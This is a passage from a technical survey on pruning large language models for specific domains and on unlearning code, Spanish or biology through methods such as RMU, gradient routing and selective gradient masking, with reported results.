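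A compromise score that gave more weight to the size of an expert's contribution did better, but still trailed REAP by 32 points when Jha kept a quarter of the experts. Jha takes this as evidence that quality falls as specificity replaces size in the ranking. But the compromise score, unlike REAP, also counts how often the router chooses an expert. This may explain some of the gap, because routing mass, which also depends on that frequency, failed completely with the same share of experts kept. Ranking experts by F on coding text alone would separate the two effects. In Gemma 4, the contrastive ranking did about as well as output length, so the case for size over specificity is weaker there.

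The best ranking also differs between the models. REAP averages only over the tokens an expert receives, so it favours experts that are rarely chosen but have a large effect when they are. Routing mass favours experts that the router chooses often, and in Gemma 4 it beat REAP by 12.8 points. Jha does not claim to know why. Gemma 4 has half as many experts per layer, each wider, and its router applies an extra learned scale to each expert. It also runs an ordinary feed-forward block beside the experts. Two models are too few to show which of these differences matters.

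Jha's figures also suggest that there is no single set of "code experts" in Qwen. Two random halves of a layer would share 50% of their experts on average. The halves chosen by output size and by routing frequency shared only 56% to 64%, yet both kept most of the model's coding ability. Since random halves fail, each good half probably contains a core of indispensable experts, and the model can do without many of the others. (A finer method could use a score such as RAMP to remove neurons inside the experts.)

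When memory is limited, storing the full model's weights at lower precision is often better than pruning. Jha also tested a publicly available version of the full Qwen model with about 3 bits per weight. It used less memory than the pruned, half-sized model at 8 bits and scored 4.8 points higher on MBPP+. Pruning did better only when the full model would have needed to be cut to about 2 bits per weight to fit in memory, and then only on HumanEval+.

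### Pruning models without experts

An ordinary, or dense, model has no experts to delete, so researchers remove neurons or individual weights. In *Pruning General Large Language Models into Customized Expert Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) present Cus-Prun, a method that lets the user specify a language, a subject area and a task, such as summarising Korean legal texts. For each of the three, Cus-Prun finds the neurons whose removal changes a layer's output least on texts of that kind. It deletes only the neurons that are unimportant for all three.

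Cus-Prun removed 25% of Llama 3 8B, and three of the resulting models kept between 83% and 94% of the original's performance. But these models were not very specialised. In broader tests, they kept 83% to 92% of the original's performance on the abilities they were built for, and 80% on general English tests. Cus-Prun seems to be good at finding neurons that matter little to any task, which is useful for compression but provides less evidence about separate domains.

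Puccioni, Farshin and colleagues (2025), in *Deriving Coding-Specific Sub-Models from LLMs using Resource-Efficient Pruning*, set half of CodeLlama-13B's weights to zero. They ranked weights by absolute value times input size, the same score that *Math Neurosurgery* used to find weights for mathematics. To measure input size, they used 128 samples of one programming language. The model had ten attempts at each HumanEval problem, and the table shows the percentage it solved:

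| Language of the samples | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 71.0 | 68.3 | 64.1 | 67.7 |
| Python | **61.0** | 55.2 | 54.2 | 59.3 |
| Java | 56.1 | **60.1** | 54.2 | 55.6 |
| C++ | 56.0 | 54.2 | **57.1** | 56.3 |
| JavaScript | 56.7 | 55.7 | 50.9 | **60.2** |

In every language, pruning with samples from that language gave the best result. The effect in the table is modest, though Puccioni and colleagues call it strong language specificity. Pruning with matching samples lowered scores by 7 to 10 points, and using samples from the wrong language lowered them by another 1 to 6. The model pruned with Python samples was almost as good at JavaScript as the one pruned with JavaScript samples. The ablation results for Llama also showed a link between these two languages.

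In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5 models already specialised for mathematics or code. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's speciality than on dialogue and reading comprehension, divided by its standard deviation. Deleting the 10% of neurons with the highest scores reduced accuracy on the speciality to nearly zero, while the models' answers on the other tasks changed much less. This is good evidence that those neurons are necessary for the domain.

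Deleting the 20% of neurons at the other end of the ranking also lowered accuracy, from 94% to 86% in the larger mathematics model and from 85% to 66% in the larger code model. Siam and colleagues report that models can lose about 15–20% of their neurons before accuracy falls steeply. Their smallest code model, however, lost 15 points when they removed only 5%.

They attribute part of the damage to their score, which has the same weakness as Jha's contrastive ranking. A neuron with an activation of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on other text gets the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4 if their standard deviations are equal, although the first is five times as active on mathematics. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning as a Domain-specific LLM Extractor*, had already tried to avoid this problem by combining each weight's importance for medicine or law with its importance for general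 text. They report results comparable to the full model's after setting half of LLaMA-2's weights to zero.

### Removing code and keeping the rest

Armstrong's team ablated code-selective neurons to learn what they do, but the same operation can serve to remove an ability. Researchers call this *unlearning*. Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, used it to remove coding from several older models. They scored each neuron as follows:

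score(n) = importance on text to forget / (importance on text to keep + ε)

A feed-forward neuron's importance is its average absolute activation. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The researchers deleted the 2% of neurons with the highest scores, recalculated the remaining neurons' scores, and repeated the process. Recalculating matters because other neurons may take over the functions of deleted ones.

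This is almost the same ratio as Jha's contrastive score, yet it works much better here. A component that serves all text gets a ratio near 1, so it survives when a method removes high-ratio components but is lost when a method keeps only those. A specialist model still needs such components, so specificity is a poor guide to what to keep, though it is a reasonable guide to what can be deleted safely.

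Pochinkov and Schoots cut the accuracy of Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter OPT model on code by about 35%, while its accuracy on other text fell by 5%. When they cut accuracy on code by about 80%, accuracy on other text fell by 20%, so the further cuts did proportionally more damage to other text. At one stage, perplexity had risen 64-fold on code and doubled on other text, which corresponds to increases in loss of 4.2 and 0.7 nats.

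Shared components limit how much of a domain can be removed without harming others. Once the neurons used mainly for code are gone, the remaining coding ability depends on neurons also used for other text, so removing more of it does increasing damage to the model's performance on that text. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, as one would expect if programming languages share more components with each other than with general text.

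Feed-forward neurons were usually easier to separate than units in the attention blocks. In OPT-1.3B, the largest gap between the drop in code accuracy and the drop in general accuracy was 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention units. In Pythia-1.4B, the two gaps were nearly equal, at 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots suggest that dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, may explain the difference. Of the language models they compared, only Pythia was trained without it. This surprised them, because they had expected dropout to make neurons more redundant and so harder to separate. They did not test the explanation by training the same model with and without dropout, and the models differ in other ways too.

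### Missing knowledge or hidden knowledge?

A model that scores zero on code after pruning may still contain knowledge of code. It may be unable to answer in the required form, as seemed to happen in several ablation studies, or it may retain most of the knowledge but lack a working connection between that knowledge and the output. Pochinkov and Schoots also ask whether their method removes coding principles or only the ability to handle prompts that look like code.

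One way to test whether a domain has been removed is to train the model on it again and see how quickly it recovers. If the knowledge is gone, relearning should take about as long as it would for a model that never had it. Pochinkov and Schoots did not run this test because of the resources it required. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which models pruned to remove a concept relearned it very quickly.

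In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared unlearning a domain with never training on it, using models with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They applied RMU to one model. RMU is a common unlearning method that doesn't prune a finished model but fine-tunes it to corrupt its internal vectors on unwanted text, here biology. The model recovered its original performance on biology after 50 steps of retraining, while a model that had never seen the articles labelled as biology needed 325 steps to reach that level. Most of what RMU appeared to remove must therefore still have been in the weights.

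Jha deleted three quarters of Qwen's experts, then trained the router, the attention blocks and the always-active expert on fewer than 2,000 answers from the full model, most of them about coding. The remaining routed experts did not change. Perplexity on general chat fell from 30.9 to 9.4, much of the way back to the full model's 5.2. Since the deleted experts were still missing, much of the ability they seemed to hold was probably still present elsewhere in the model.

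### Giving a domain its place during training

An alternative is to decide before training where a domain's knowledge should go. In ordinary training, the model predicts a token, and an algorithm works backwards from the error to calculate a gradient for every weight. Every text can therefore change every part of the model. Cloud and colleagues limit this with *gradient routing*. For a neuron with activation a, they replace the gradient that flows back through it with

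m × ∂L/∂a

where L is the loss and the mask m depends on the text. With m = 1, the neuron's input weights learn as usual. With m = 0, they learn nothing from that token through this path. The neuron still contributes to the prediction in both cases.

In their first removal experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and treated every story that mentioned forests or trees as text to forget. They added neurons to some layers, directed most of the learning from selected tokens in these stories to the new neurons, and deleted those neurons after training. They then briefly trained the model on the other stories to repair general damage.

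When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed more of the domain than filtering, which means training without the labelled stories. The proposed explanation is *absorption*: labelled stories create useful features in the extra neurons, which then also help to predict unlabelled forest stories, leaving less error for the rest of the model to learn from. A rival design with separate feed-forward blocks for the two kinds of story failed when labels were missing, because the forest block was not used on unlabelled stories.

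The method also made the model worse at the stories it was meant to keep. When the labels were complete and the results were corrected for this general damage, the model resisted relearning no better than one treated with RMU.

Cloud and colleagues also tried to confine virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a model with 700 million parameters. They masked gradients on 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the neurons raised the loss by 1.69 nats on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text, so deletion alone was not selective. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two biology texts, the loss remained 0.18 nats higher on hazardous biology and 0.03 nats higher on web text. The biology figure was almost the same when they left out the 20 tokens, so the effect extended beyond those words.

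### Confining Spanish and biology

Shilov and colleagues changed where the mask applies. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation also changes what earlier layers learn, and it doesn't stop the neuron's output weights from learning. Their method, *selective gradient masking*, calculates all gradients normally and then discards those for the weights it wants to protect. In each layer, it reserves one of 32 attention heads and 64 feed-forward neurons for the domain to be removed:

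| Training text | Parts that make the prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the domain to remove | all | reserved parts |
| Labelled as other text | all except the reserved parts | the rest |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

The second row teaches the model to work without the reserved parts, so that setting them to zero after training does less harm.

The first experiment removed Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Leakage of Spanish into the rest of the model was measured by how much Spanish text an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. When 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, was left unlabelled, the leakage was equivalent to about 1 million tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. Leakage was lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million parameters.

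This slightly raised the model's loss on English. When 1% of the Spanish was left unlabelled, the model was about as good at English as a filtered model 80% of the way through its training.

The Wikipedia experiment is a harder test, because biology articles are in the same language as the others and share most of their words. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a weak filter, which removed only articles labelled as biology, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. As intended, their model was worse at biology than either filtered model at any given loss on general topics. It performed as well on general topics as an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

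Performance fell more on subjects close to biology. On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the model did worse than the weakly filtered one but better than the strictly filtered one. Even the weak filter raised the loss on these subjects compared with no filter. Part of this drop therefore comes from the subjects' overlap with biology, which no arrangement of the weights could avoid.

Knowledge was also slow to return. The team retrained each model on equal parts biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as an unfiltered model:

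| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The original training set contains about 137 million tokens of biology articles, so relearning took the equivalent of two thirds of them. The comparison slightly favours the new method, because its model started with worse general performance. When the team compared it with weakly filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match that performance, its advantage disappeared in the later stages of retraining. Still, relearning was about as slow as for a model that had never seen the labelled articles.

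These results come from small models, and the team measured loss rather than testing whether a model could answer questions or help with a dangerous task. Shilov and colleagues also expect that a user could still supply the missing information in a prompt.

### Planned and unplanned specialisation

The biology result bears on the proposal by Armstrong's team that a domain gets its own neurons only if its tokens already differ from those of other text. Shilov's model learned most of its biology in reserved parts even though biology articles consist largely of ordinary English words. Shared words therefore don't prevent a subject from having its own components. They may only mean that ordinary training gives the model no reason to keep the subject apart. (Wikipedia's biology articles include many short entries on single species, so a distinctive format may have made this easier.)

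Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with masking and measured how much training on Spanish text would change its weights without the mask. The reserved parts received by far the largest changes relative to their size. Once a component serves a domain, further text from that domain seems to reinforce its specialisation. The same process could help to preserve French or Chinese neurons that arise by chance early in ordinary training, though the experiment did not test this.

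Parts of a model that are reserved for a domain during training are easier to remove than parts that specialise on their own, because the training also teaches the rest of the model to work without them. Ordinary training doesn't do this for neurons that respond mainly to French, which may also help process Spanish or have other neurons that can do the same job. But developers have to choose the reserved domain before training begins, whereas they can prune any trained model.
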